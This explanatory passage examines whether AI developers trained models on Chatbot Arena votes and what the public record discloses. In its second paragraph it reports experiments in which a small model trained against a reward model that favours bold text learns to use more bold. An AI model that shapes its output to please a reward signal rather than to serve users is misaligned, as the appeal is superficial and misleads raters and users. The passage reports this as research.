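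Cohere's researchers trained a model on arena data as an experiment for a paper, but the paper doesn't claim that any released Cohere model was trained on such data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Google and Amazon tested private variants on Arena. They could have chosen between the variants by score, but neither company appears to have disclosed whether it did. OpenAI has confirmed that it used feedback from ChatGPT but, as far as the public record shows, has not confirmed training on arena votes. Anthropic and xAI seem to have published nothing about whether they trained on arena votes.

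No published study traces the formatting of a released assistant to arena votes. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that when a reward model gives higher scores to bold text, a small model trained with it can learn to use more bold. Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on ChatGPT or Gemini because the developers do not disclose the mix of examples, ratings and feedback used to train those assistants.
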